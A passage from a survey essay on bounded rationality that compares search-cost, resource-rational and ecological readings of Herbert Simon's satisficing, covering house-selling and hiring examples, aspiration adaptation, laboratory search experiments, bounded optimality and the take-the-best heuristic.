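Suppose such a seller starts with an acceptance price of $24,500 and lowers it by $500 after each refusal. In the market described above, the first offer has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, the second 10 per cent, the third 15 per cent, and so on. The seller needs 5.29 offers on average, gets about $23,680 for the house and nets about $22,620 after search costs. That is only $380 less than the best policy yields, even though the seller used neither the distribution of offers nor the cost of obtaining them.

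Suppose the market is worse than anyone thought, and offers range from $10,000 to $20,000. A seller who calculated an acceptance price of $23,000 from the old figures and keeps to it never sells, but goes on paying $200 for each offer. The adjusting seller refuses the first ten offers, because the acceptance price has not yet fallen below $20,000, and then sells much as before. This takes 15.29 offers on average and nets about $15,620. Someone who knew the true range would set an acceptance price of $18,000 and net $18,000, so not knowing it now costs the adjusting seller about $2,380.

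The starting price and the size of the step are illustrative, but they affect the result considerably. If the seller started at $30,000 with the same step, eleven hopeless offers would come first. They would cost $2,200 and reduce the net proceeds in the better market to about $20,420, not much more than the seller would get by taking the first offer. Simon's procedure therefore still requires the seller to have a rough idea of what would be a high price, though not to know the full probability distribution.

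The comparison is also somewhat unfair to optimal search, since a sensible optimizer would notice that offers were far below expectations. McCall considered searchers who never revise their opinion of the market and searchers who do. Those who overrate their market and never revise their opinion search for longer than they expect to and longer than they should. If house offers actually run from $14,000 to $24,000, a seller who holds out for $23,000 waits for ten offers instead of the expected five and nets $21,500, which is $500 below the best result. The other searchers use each offer to update their estimate of the distribution by Bayes' rule and adjust their acceptance level accordingly. Their standard falls after several poor offers, as it does in Simon's account.

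Learning of this kind is the best answer the search-cost reading has to the problem of ignorance, but it demands still more of the searcher, who needs a probability for every distribution the market might have before seeing the first offer. Stigler acknowledged that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary or, therefore, how much search is rational. He left that problem to others, remarking that people usually know something about the markets they enter.

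Some optimal stopping rules need very little information. Artinger and colleagues describe the best-known one, for an employer who interviews a known number of applicants in random order and cannot call anyone back. The employer can tell only how each applicant ranks among those seen so far. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should turn away the first 37 per cent and then hire the next applicant who is better than all of them. The opening sample sets the aspiration level, and the employer doesn't need to know how talent is distributed. But the goal is odd, because it treats hiring the second-best applicant as no better than hiring the worst. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller found that an employer with other aims, such as a good hire on average, should use a smaller opening sample.

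### Standards that move and options that people invent

In the simplest search model, the acceptance level is fixed and the agent decides only whether to stop. Simon expected this level, the agent's aspiration level, to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. These adjustments make it likely that there will eventually be a satisfactory option, but not too many. He admitted that the principle was vague and gave no formula for the size of the adjustments.

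An agent can also respond to failure by widening the set of options it considers. Simon called an organism more persistent if it relied more on widening the set and less on lowering its standards. He had seen people widen the set when he gave friends and students a problem about running a hot-dog stand, in which the profit depended heavily on an event whose probability they could not calculate. They disliked the option that could bring either a large profit or ruin, and they tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event, even though the problem allowed only certain options. A model in which offers arrive from a given distribution cannot represent this response. A theorist could add a cost of inventing options, but would then need to know how good the new options were likely to be, which the inventor can hardly know in advance.

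Used-car dealers provide evidence of moving standards outside the laboratory. In a 2016 study of online sales, which Artinger and colleagues summarize, Artinger and Gigerenzer found that almost all dealers start with a high price, keep it for a fixed time, and then lower it, usually by a predetermined amount, until the car sells. A dealer may therefore ask different prices for two nearly identical cars because one has been on the lot longer. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices in the market but did not predict this pattern over time.

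Dealers in areas with denser populations and more dealerships waited less time before cutting a price. This makes economic sense because a dealer in a busy market finds out sooner that a price is too high. It fits the search-cost reading insofar as the dealers respond to the costs and benefits of waiting. But regular cuts of a set size look more like the behavior of Simon's adjusting seller than that of someone who recalculates the best price as information comes in.

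### Goals without a common scale

The reservation-price rule compares a cost with a gain, so both must be on the same scale. Suppose one buyer offers $23,500 for the house and wants to move in next week, while another offers $22,500 and will let the seller stay until summer. The seller can't apply the rule without first putting a dollar value on the extra months. McCall noted that a job offer has several characteristics and assumed that the searcher had already converted them into a single measure.

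Simon's separate minimums, such as those for salary and climate in the choice of a job, avoid the conversion. If the pay-off has components V₁, V₂ and so on, with minimums k₁, k₂ and so on, an outcome is satisfactory when Vᵢ is at least kᵢ for every i. Simon pointed out that the components may be one person's goals, the pay-offs to different members of a group, or the different results that a single uncertain choice could have. For a group, a satisfactory decision is one that every member can accept. For an uncertain choice, the minimum is a guaranteed pay-off. The usual theory needs weights in each case, such as probabilities for the uncertain results, but Simon argued that agents often have none.

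Someone who sets separate minimums for salary and climate will reject a job that pays twice the required salary if the town is slightly too cold. If people do trade off their goals, even roughly, this rule doesn't use all the information they have.

The German economist Reinhard Selten developed the idea of separate minimums into a theory of how aspirations change, beginning with a paper he wrote with Heinz Sauermann. In *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) illustrates the theory with a firm that cares about profit and market share but cannot say how much of one is worth how much of the other. The firm has a scale of possible aspiration levels for each goal, such as a profit of 1, 2 or 3 million and a share of 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent. It does not know at the start which combinations are feasible, but it can check any one of them. It also ranks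 the goals by urgency, and this ranking may change as its aspirations do.

Suppose that the firm starts with a profit of 1 million and a market share of 10 per cent, which is feasible. Profit is the more urgent goal, so the firm tries 2 million with the same share, which is also feasible. Market share is now more urgent, so the firm tries 15 per cent, and this is feasible too. It next tries a profit of 3 million, but this is not feasible with a 15 per cent share, so it turns to the less urgent goal and raises the share to 20 per cent. Neither goal can now go any higher, so the firm stops and carries out the plan. If its starting point had not been feasible, the firm would first have lowered one designated goal until the plan was feasible, and then tried to improve from there.

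A profit of 3 million with a share of 10 per cent might also have been feasible. The firm never compares that combination with the one it has reached, because it has no exchange rate between profit and share. In this respect Selten's theory is further from optimal search than Simon's example of the adjusting seller. The seller could in principle calculate how much money the bumbling procedure loses, but there is no such figure for Selten's firm.

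*Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch 2012) reports an experiment that tested the theory by letting people define their own goals. Participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and were paid according to total profit. They knew only which factors influenced which others, in what direction and whether with a delay. They could choose short-term goals such as current profit, product quality or brand awareness, set a level for each, and have the computer check whether the combination was feasible. In 92 per cent of periods they ended up with more than one goal. As the theory predicts, they usually raised exactly one aspiration when an improvement was possible, lowered exactly one when the combination was infeasible, and otherwise went on to the next period. The most successful participant earned over 94 per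 cent of the profit possible under full optimization with exact knowledge of the model.

Selten also reports an experiment in which participants managed a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. One group had to set goals, including the rate of loan defaults that the institution should be able to survive. The other group only chose how much to invest and borrow. The second group took on more and more risk as quiet periods passed, although those periods gave no evidence of how bad a crisis would be. The first group's exposure rose much less. This suggests that aspirations can improve decisions as well as save effort. In both experiments, though, the software made it easy to behave as the theory predicts. It prompted participants to state goals, and in the monopoly experiment it immediately and correctly showed them what was feasible, which a real firm has to discover.

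An agent may lack probabilities as well as exchange rates between goals. Güth (2008), in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, points out that an agent without probabilities can still avoid plainly inferior choices. This weaker standard usually leaves a set of optimal choices instead of a single one. In the experiments he reviews, people's choices violate even this standard.

### Watching people search

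Final choices reveal little about how people made them. A person who ends up with a mediocre option may have stopped early, or may have examined everything and judged the options badly. Murawski and Bossaerts had to infer from the length of people's efforts whether they had an aspiration level. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found a way to record which option people considered best at each moment of the search.

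The participants, students at New York University, chose among sums of money written out in words as additions and subtractions. Each set contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved three or seven operations. The students had seen a graph of how the values were distributed, with a mean of about $4 and a maximum of $35. In an ordinary version of the task without a time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option in 7 per cent of rounds with 10 three-operation options and in 65 per cent of rounds with 40 seven-operation options.

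In the main experiment, 76 students faced 1,066 such sets, with up to two minutes for each. They could change their selection at any time. The computer picked a random moment, unknown to the student, and only the selection at that moment counted for payment. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, so the sequence of selections shows how their search progressed.

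Most students searched as Simon described. When they changed their selection, they usually moved to a higher value, which indicates that they worked out one option at a time and kept the better one. By this measure, 68 of the 76 were sequential searchers. These students also tended to continue while their best option was below a certain value and to stop once it was above. Caplin and colleagues estimated that value for each condition:

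| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

With these levels, a fixed stopping rule correctly describes about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue for simple sums and 78 per cent for complicated ones, compared with 50 per cent for stopping at random. This slightly overstates the fit, because the levels come from the same decisions the rule is tested on. But rival explanations did worse. If the students had searched for a set time, those who found a good option at once would have kept searching, but they stopped early. If they had examined every option and only miscalculated, their errors would have had to be enormous, and they would have switched to worse options much more often than they did.

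Caplin and colleagues also tested whether the stopping level was optimal, using three predictions derived from a model of optimal search. The level should be lower for complicated sums, because each takes more effort to evaluate, and it was. It should not depend on the number of options, since the expected gain from working out one more sum is the same whether ten or forty are on the screen, but it rose by more than half between the smallest sets and the largest. The level should also fall over time, because later discoveries are less likely to count for payment, but the researchers found no sign of this. A fixed level conflicted with 24 per cent of the relevant comparisons, and a falling one with 32 per cent.

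Despite these failures, people seem to search less when the rewards of searching are smaller, as the search-cost reading requires. Averaged across conditions, the students missed the best option in 33.7 per cent of rounds in the ordinary task. A separate group of 29 students, who did the same task with a two-minute limit, missed it in 39.5 per cent. In the main experiment, where late discoveries might be worthless, the figure was 43.6 per cent. But the students did not adjust their standards as precisely as the theory requires. Caplin and colleagues suggest that they brought a habit from everyday life, where values are uncertain and a large selection is a reason to search for longer. The habit did not help in the laboratory, where they already knew the distribution.

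Results from other methods are also mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eye movements as they chose from sets of different sizes. Their subjects were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Practice may help, since people who can learn from experience come close to an optimal stopping rule in the studies that Artinger and colleagues review, but few people sell enough houses to learn this way.

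Data from real shopping are harder to reconcile with a fixed acceptance level. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, lists two signs of satisficing that should appear in search records. People should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at all of them, and they should be more likely to stop after seeing a good one. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, found neither sign in data on online browsing and purchases. Shoppers went back to sellers they had visited earlier, and the prices they had seen did not affect whether they searched further. Their behavior fit Stigler's original model, in which buyers decide in advance how many sellers to visit, better than a model in which buyers decide after each visit whether to continue, even though deciding after each visit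 is more efficient.

The missing effect of prices is the more serious finding against Simon, because any shopper with an aspiration level for price should be more likely to stop after finding a low price. Going back to an earlier offer is a problem only if the aspiration level is fixed. A shopper whose level falls may well return to an offer that was not good enough an hour earlier.

Chess players, by contrast, do appear to satisfice. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) modeled people who misjudge options more often when those options are complex. Satisficers and maximizers behave differently in the model, and hundreds of millions of moves by highly experienced players fit the satisficing version. This is strong evidence against the idea that players compare all their moves and choose the one that seems best, but weaker evidence against the search-cost reading, in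 which people also stop before examining every option. Testing whether chess players stop at the right point would require knowing what they give up by thinking for another minute and how much it would improve their move.

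## Making the best use of a limited mind

Stigler's model of shopping includes the cost of visiting each dealer but assumes that comparing their prices takes no effort. The resource-rational interpretation also counts the time and effort of thinking. On this view, a rational agent uses the best procedure its limited cognitive capacity allows, taking that time and effort into account.

Putting a price on thinking can determine how long to think when limits on computation alone do not. In the ten-item knapsack problem, one pass of the greedy method finds a set worth 322, ten passes find one worth 367, and checking all 1,024 sets finds the best one, worth 375. Suppose the values are in dollars, a pass takes one minute, and checking a set takes ten seconds. The nine extra passes earn $45 in nine minutes, which is worthwhile if an hour of the person's time is worth less than $300. Checking every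 set earns another $8 but takes about two hours and forty minutes longer, which is worthwhile only if an hour is worth less than $3. Most people's time is worth between these two amounts, so ten passes is the best of the three options for them.

The person with the pencil can't do this calculation beforehand, because it depends on results they can get only by doing the work. But they may know how well each method usually does on problems of this kind. Resource-rational theorists therefore compare methods over many problems rather than looking for the best act in each one.

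### From the best act to the best program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian defined this idea exactly. They began with the failings of three other standards. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which leaves no time to work out what that action is. A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end would meet this standard, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock.

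The third standard, metalevel rationality, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 proposed maximizing expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. For each decision, the agent picks the best combination of a line of thought and an action. But choosing a line of thought also takes thought, and is often harder than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the difficulty by optimizing the agent's program, which then controls all its thinking. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs that M can run, and C a class of environments, in which each environment E has probability p(E). If M runs program l in environment E, a certain history of events follows, h(l, M, E), and U gives the value of that history. The value of the program is its expected utility over the whole class:

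V(l, M, C) = Σ p(E) × U(h(l, M, E)), summed over every E in C.

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among those the machine can run:

l* = argmax V(l, M, C), taken over every l in L.

The formula has no separate penalty for thinking because the history already includes the delays. If a chess program thinks for too long, it runs out of time and loses, so U is low. U is the designer's measure of success, and the agent does not need to represent it.

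A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected results against a given population of chess grandmasters. Bounded optimality is therefore always attainable in principle, while perfect rationality usually isn't. Finding the best program is a separate problem, which Russell and Subramanian did not try to solve for chess.

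They did find the best programs for a much simpler machine, which runs ready-made decision procedures one after another. One such machine is a mail sorter that must read the address on each letter and route it before the next one arrives. For example, three procedures might take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is always at 8 seconds, the machine should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds, the slowest procedure has a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure first would provide a fallback answer but delay the better one, and the pair's expected value is also 0.25. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount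 c, the machine should follow the same rule as for the knapsack above and run the procedure with the highest quality minus c times its running time.

Such limits can also change how it is rational to behave towards others. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. When the game is repeated a known number of times, unbounded players defect in every round. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players who are simple machines have an equilibrium in which they essentially cooperate, if their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

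### From programs to minds

In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) turned bounded optimality into a method for explaining human behaviour. They avoided the name "bounded rationality" because it had come to suggest a rejection of optimality. The theorist specifies a machine, an environment to which it has adapted, and a utility function, derives the best program from these, and compares what the program does with what people do. The behaviour to be explained plays no part in deriving the program, so a match is evidence for the theory. They add that a match is evidence for a particular limit only if a machine without that limit would have behaved differently.

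In one of their examples, people must name the pitch of a tone and press a button in response to a visual pattern. They earn more points for faster responses but lose points if they press the button before they speak. One theory of the mind, ACT-R, allows people to select only one response at a time, while another, EPIC, allows them to select several at once. The theorist keeps everything else the same, derives the best program for each version of the mind, and uses reaction times to judge between the theories. People may leave a gap between speaking and pressing because they cannot select both responses at once, or because the gap protects them from losing points. These explanations are easy to confuse unless the theorist calculates how large a gap each version of the mind should leave.

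Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same principle to single judgments and decisions. If H is the set of heuristics that a person's brain can carry out, the best one is

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, taken over every h in H.

The first term is the expected utility of the result. The second is the expected cost of reaching it, which depends on how long the heuristic takes, how much of the mind's capacity it occupies, and what that capacity could have achieved elsewhere. Lieder and Griffiths use this cost to represent the rest of the person's life, because they divide life into episodes to make the problem manageable. In principle, they would choose a mind for its results over a whole lifetime, as Russell and Subramanian choose a program. Since nobody knows the environment completely, they also define a weaker optimum, the best heuristic given what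 the person knows about the environment from experience and evolution. On their account, people seldom have to solve the equation themselves, because they usually already have the solution through evolution and learning.

Their method has five steps. The researcher states the problem that a mental capacity solves, proposes a set of elementary operations and the resources each one uses, derives the best procedure that those operations allow, and tests it against behaviour. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the account of the problem or of the mind and begins again. The process ends when the predictions are good enough or the assumptions about the mind are realistic enough.

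### How many samples to take

Someone driving to the airport has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. They might imagine the traffic once and take whichever route looks better, or imagine it several times and take the route that looks better most often. Suppose each imagined case, or sample, favours the right route 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and takes 0.2 seconds. A majority of three samples is then right 78.4 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If the person makes a long series of such choices, the best number of samples is the one that produces the most correct choices per minute.

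| Samples | Correct choices | Correct per minute if acting takes 1 second | Correct per minute if acting takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 30.0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 35.0 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 29.4 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 25.1 | 4.57 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 21.8 | 4.60 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 19.3 | 4.58 |

Going from one sample to three increases accuracy by 12 per cent. When acting takes one second, the extra samples also lengthen each decision by a third, so the person gets fewer choices right per minute. When acting takes ten seconds, they lengthen it by only 4 per cent, so the extra thought is worthwhile. In that case five samples do better still, and seven are best by a small margin.

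In *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), the samples come from the person's own uncertain beliefs, which makes extra samples less useful. If those beliefs give one route a 70 per cent chance of being better, even someone who computed the chances perfectly would be right only 70 per cent of the time. A person who takes one sample chooses that route 70 per cent of the time and is right 58 per cent of the time. Three samples raise this to 61 per cent and five to 63 per cent.

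Vul and colleagues averaged over all degrees of confidence, from an even chance to certainty. If a mistake loses as much as a correct choice gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If there is no penalty for mistakes and a sample takes as long as an action, a person does best to guess without sampling. In 100 seconds they could make 100 one-second guesses and get about 50 right, or make 50 considered choices and get at most 50 right. More flexible rules, which let the person stop early when the first samples agree, lead to similar numbers of samples.

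The 58 per cent is also the success rate in the symbol-guessing experiment that Simon reported. He thought the subjects named each symbol about as often as it occurred because they were looking for a pattern, but someone who took one sample for each prediction would do the same. Lieder and Griffiths point to experiments in which people moved towards always naming the more common symbol as the rewards increased. This fits the sampling explanation, because more thought is worthwhile when more is at stake. However, well-paid subjects might also have looked harder for a pattern and concluded that there wasn't one.

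Vul and colleagues describe better evidence for small samples, from a reanalysis by Noah Goodman and others. More than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories, then classified seven test items. Their average answers matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But each person's seven answers looked as if they came from only one rule or a few. This suggests that people take few samples, but it does not show that taking few is optimal, which depends on how long each sample takes.

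### Anchoring

People's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to their starting point. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, attribute this anchoring bias to people repeatedly adjusting a first guess. With enough adjustments, the first guess no longer matters. But estimates become reasonably accurate well before that point, so a person whose time is valuable should stop while the estimate is still biased towards the first guess.

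For example, suppose a person's first guess is typically off by 100 units, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. Each unit of error costs a cent, and each adjustment takes time worth 4 cents. The eighth adjustment reduces the error from about 21 units to 17, which saves slightly more than 4 cents. The ninth would save less than 4 cents, so the person should stop at eight and accept the remaining error. If each adjustment costs 8 cents, the person should stop at five, with an error of about 33 units. If adjustments still cost 4 cents but each unit of error costs 2 cents, the person should make eleven adjustments and end up about 9 units off.

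Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested both predictions in two experiments. Participants adjusted their estimates less when time cost more and adjusted them more when errors cost more, whether they had produced the first guess themselves or the experimenters had provided it. These results are hard to explain if anchoring is a defect that incentives cannot affect. But almost any theory in which people try harder when accuracy is rewarded would predict changes in the same direction, so the experiments are stronger evidence that people adapt their effort than that they adapt it optimally. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* goes further, because it accounts for ten anchoring phenomena with a single model.

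### Planning a route

People's planning is easier to compare with an optimum when part of it is observable. In an online experiment published in 2022, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web, three steps at a time. Each place in the web was equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on a place to reveal its value before they moved, but each click took three seconds, and at first they could reveal only places next to the start or to one they had already revealed. The researchers calculated the best click at every stage and when it was best to stop clicking.

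On average, participants earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. About 82 per cent of their clicks continued a route that looked best so far, compared with 52 per cent for random clicking. The optimal strategy also does this at least three-quarters of the time.

In a second experiment, 298 people planned routes through webs where the large gains and losses lay at the first step, at the last step, or at any step. People compared the beginnings of several routes when the large amounts lay at the first step, but followed one route to its end before looking at another when they lay at the last. The optimal strategy changes in the same way. This is stronger evidence than the anchoring results, because the researchers predicted both how much people would plan and in what order.

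A third experiment allowed people to reveal any place at any time. When the large values were at the end, people looked there first, as the optimal strategy requires. But when the values were similar throughout, they usually worked forwards from the start. About 92 per cent of their clicks were on places whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal strategy. The researchers suggested that planning backwards takes extra mental effort, and they added a bias towards forward search to their model. In a fourth experiment, on planning a road trip, the optimal model with this bias predicted behaviour best. Without the bias, it predicted behaviour less well than a simple rule of revealing all the nearest places first.

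The bias is a reasonable guess about the mind, and it didn't hurt performance much. But the researchers added it to the model because people had departed from the optimum, and in the road-trip experiment it determined whether the optimal model or a simple rule fitted best. They also estimated each person's cost per click from that person's own clicks. They tested each model on rounds they had not used to estimate it, which guards against mistaking noise for strategy but can't show that the estimated cost is real.

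People can get good results without following the optimal procedure. In earlier research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, although only about 55 per cent of their steps matched the optimal strategy. Lieder and Griffiths concede that if many procedures do almost equally well, evolution and learning need not settle on the best one.

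### The charge of after-the-fact fitting

The sampling example shows how easily a theorist could excuse a poor procedure. If acting takes ten seconds and each sample takes 0.2 seconds, seven samples are best, so a person who takes only one appears to think too little. If each sample takes one second instead, the same behaviour is optimal, because one sample yields 3.82 correct choices per minute and three yield 3.62. One sample is best whenever a sample takes between about 0.64 and 4 seconds. A theorist who may choose the sampling time after seeing the behaviour can almost always find one that makes the person rational, just as any acceptance price for a house is optimal at some search cost.

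One experimental result seems to count against the view that people make the best use of their limited minds. When people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and would earn the most by balancing speed against accuracy, they gather too much evidence before answering. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) recommend responding to such failures by revising the theory of the mind's limits and testing it again. They acknowledge that the assumption of optimality is then "maintained (but not tested)".

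A researcher who assumes that people use their memory as well as possible can legitimately infer from their mistakes how much memory they have. But the research can't also be evidence that people are rational, because the researcher assumed it. Lieder and Griffiths call revising a model's constraints "a double-edged sword". They think researchers should measure limits independently where possible, for example with tests of working memory, and otherwise judge a model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not designed to fit. Only a procedure derived from independently established limits can serve as a standard for how people ought to reason.

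A prediction about choices between gambles comes close to meeting that demand. Participants knew how likely each event was and uncovered concealed pay-offs one at a time. A computer program searched for the best procedure for such choices and produced a form of satisficing, based on a single consideration, that no psychologist had proposed. If the stakes are low and one event is much more probable than the rest, a person should look only at the pay-offs for that event and take the first gamble whose pay-off is high enough. According to Lieder and Griffiths, a follow-up experiment found that people use this procedure specifically on the problems for which it is optimal.

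Even with independent measurements, the theorist must still decide what the machine can do. Lieder and Griffiths assume that people can count and recall but cannot apply Bayes' theorem as an elementary step. If the machine could apply it, sampling would look wasteful, and if its memory were smaller, even three samples might be too many. Such choices matter a great deal, since the neural networks of Ramadan and colleagues behaved like people only under the right combination of limits. The same behaviour can therefore be optimal for one machine and poor for another, so a model that matches behaviour shows at best that its description of the machine and its assumption of optimality are right together.

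Lieder and Griffiths allow a further exception for beliefs that rarely affect important decisions. Someone with confused ideas about astronomy may still be resource-rational, since better ideas would take effort to acquire and benefit them little. This is plausible for astronomy, but the theory loses much of its content if researchers invoke the exception whenever people reason badly. Researchers therefore need to decide which decisions matter before they look at how well people make them.

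### How far Simon's 1955 paper supports the reading

Several parts of this view come from Simon's paper. Lieder and Griffiths quote his remark that some of the environment may lie within the organism's skin, and they take it as advice to count the mind's own resources among the conditions its procedures adapt to. Lewis and colleagues cite one of his 1955 definitions as a precedent for their approach.

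In the appendix on selling a house, Simon also looks for an optimum, but over a much narrower range than bounded optimality requires. The seller always uses an acceptance price, and only its level varies. Russell and Subramanian make this objection to work on optimal aspiration levels in general, which allowed "no structural variation" in the agent's design. To find a bounded-optimal seller, Simon would have had to compare acceptance prices with every other way of selling a house that the seller's mind could manage, and count the effort each required.

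Simon's statement of the task, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also sets a weaker standard, since it requires only behaviour "compatible with" the organism's limits. Many procedures are compatible with a given mind, and most of them are not the best it could run. By 1976 Simon was closer to the resource-rational reading. Russell and Subramanian quote him as describing the problem of global optimization as "to find the least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs", but they take even this to concern deliberation about one decision at a time. The 1955 paper thus supports treating the mind's limits as constraints on rational choice, but the requirement that a rational agent run the best program within those limits came from Russell and Subramanian forty years later.

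## Bounded rationality as a fit between heuristics and environments

The psychologists who developed the ecological reading judge a procedure by its fit with the environment, and they find the more important half of Simon's theory in the sequel to his 1955 paper. A resource-rational agent simplifies because thinking takes time and effort. These psychologists make the bolder claim that a simple procedure can give better answers than a complicated one even when thinking takes neither.

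### The foraging organism of 1956

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon described a creature that needs only food. It lives on a bare surface with scattered heaps of food. It can see a short distance and store enough energy to go a while between meals. It wanders at random until it sees food, then goes straight to it and eats.

Four numbers determine how likely it is to starve. A fraction p of the points on the surface have food. From each point the creature can go on in d directions. It can see v moves ahead, and it can make H moves between meals. Since every path splits into d further paths at each point, there are dᵛ points exactly v moves ahead, and each move brings that many new points into view. The chance that a single point is empty is 1 − p, so the chance that all the new points are empty is (1 − p) to the power dᵛ. The creature must see food at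 least v moves before its energy runs out, or it will not get there in time. That leaves it H − v useful looks, and the chance that every one of them fails is

Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ).

Suppose one point in a thousand has food, each point has ten branches, and the creature can make 50 moves between meals. If it sees one move ahead, it examines 49 × 10 = 490 points in time to reach any food there, and it starves about 61 per cent of the time. If it sees two moves ahead, it examines 48 × 100 = 4,800 points and starves about 0.8 per cent of the time.

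A richer environment would help the short-sighted creature just as much. If food were ten times as common, its risk of starving would be only about 0.7 per cent per meal. With food as scarce as before, it would need enough stored energy for about 480 moves to be equally safe. How far the creature needs to see therefore depends on how common food is. Even a risk of 0.8 per cent per meal adds up to a 56 per cent chance of starving at some point over 100 meals. Seeing a third move ahead removes the danger almost completely.

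The creature does none of this arithmetic. It never estimates a probability or compares the values of two outcomes, and Simon concluded that it needs no utility function. This remains largely true when the creature has more needs. If it also needs water, it can look for whichever will run out first, food or water, without deciding how much water a heap of food is worth.

An economist could still accurately describe the creature as maximizing its chance of survival on this surface. Because food is scattered at random, no direction is better than another, so a perfect calculator with the same range of vision could do no better than wander without retracing its steps. If food grew along streams, a creature that followed them would do better than one that wandered at random. Simon's result therefore shows only that some environments make calculation unnecessary.

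Later models have varied Simon's assumptions. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of his model, shows that eyesight and direct movement matter when resources are fairly rare. In Simon's formula, seeing further always helps, but in Bhat and Redner's (2022) model, a forager that detects food at a greater distance uses more energy at every step. A forager with a short range risks starving because it misses food close by, and one with a very long range risks starving because it burns energy too fast.

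People also arrange their environments to make choice easier. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (2018) gives a formal model in which a sufficiently rich environment allows a simpler procedure to produce choices that fit consistent preferences. Its examples are sorting and filtering tools. A shopper who wants the cheapest coat in size medium can filter an online shop's list by size, sort it by price and take the first coat. The shopper gets the best coat by their own standard without comparing any two, because the shop's computer has already compared them.

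### The ant on the beach

Simon took the idea further in *The Psychology of Thinking*, which begins with an ant crossing a beach to its home. The ant knows roughly where home is but cannot foresee the obstacles, so it turns aside for each pebble or steep slope it meets. Its path, drawn on paper, is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributed this complexity to the surface of the beach, and he thought that another small creature, or a simple machine, might take much the same path to the same home. He mentioned Grey Walter's electromechanical "turtle", which explored a surface and returned to its nest to recharge. Miłkowski writes in *Models of Environment* (2016) that Simon had already acknowledged in 1956 that his account resembled Grey Walter's robots.

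Simon then put "man" in place of "ant", proposing that people, too, are quite simple and that their behaviour looks complex largely because their surroundings are complex. He limited this hypothesis to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counted the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment.

Counting memory as part of the environment makes the hypothesis much weaker than it sounds. A chess master and a beginner behave very differently when looking at the same board, but Simon would attribute most of that difference to the environment, because it lies in what they remember. The only internal factors left are a few fixed limits on how well thought can adapt to a problem. Miłkowski points out that these limits still matter for explanation because they stay the same across environments and so affect behaviour in all of them.

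### Take-the-best

Unlike the foraging creature, which sees its food directly, people have to infer most of what they want to judge from signs. The psychologist Egon Brunswik called these signs cues and measured each by how well it indicates the fact being judged in an organism's natural surroundings. He therefore wanted experimenters to choose typical situations as carefully as they choose typical people.

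Gigerenzer's group combined Brunswik's cues with Simon's satisficing. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gigerenzer and Goldstein used the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They listed the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people and recorded nine yes-or-no cues for each. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among pairs in which only one city has the feature. For example, when only one city has a team in the top football league, that city is the larger one in 87 per cent of pairs.

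| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Once an exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
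| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

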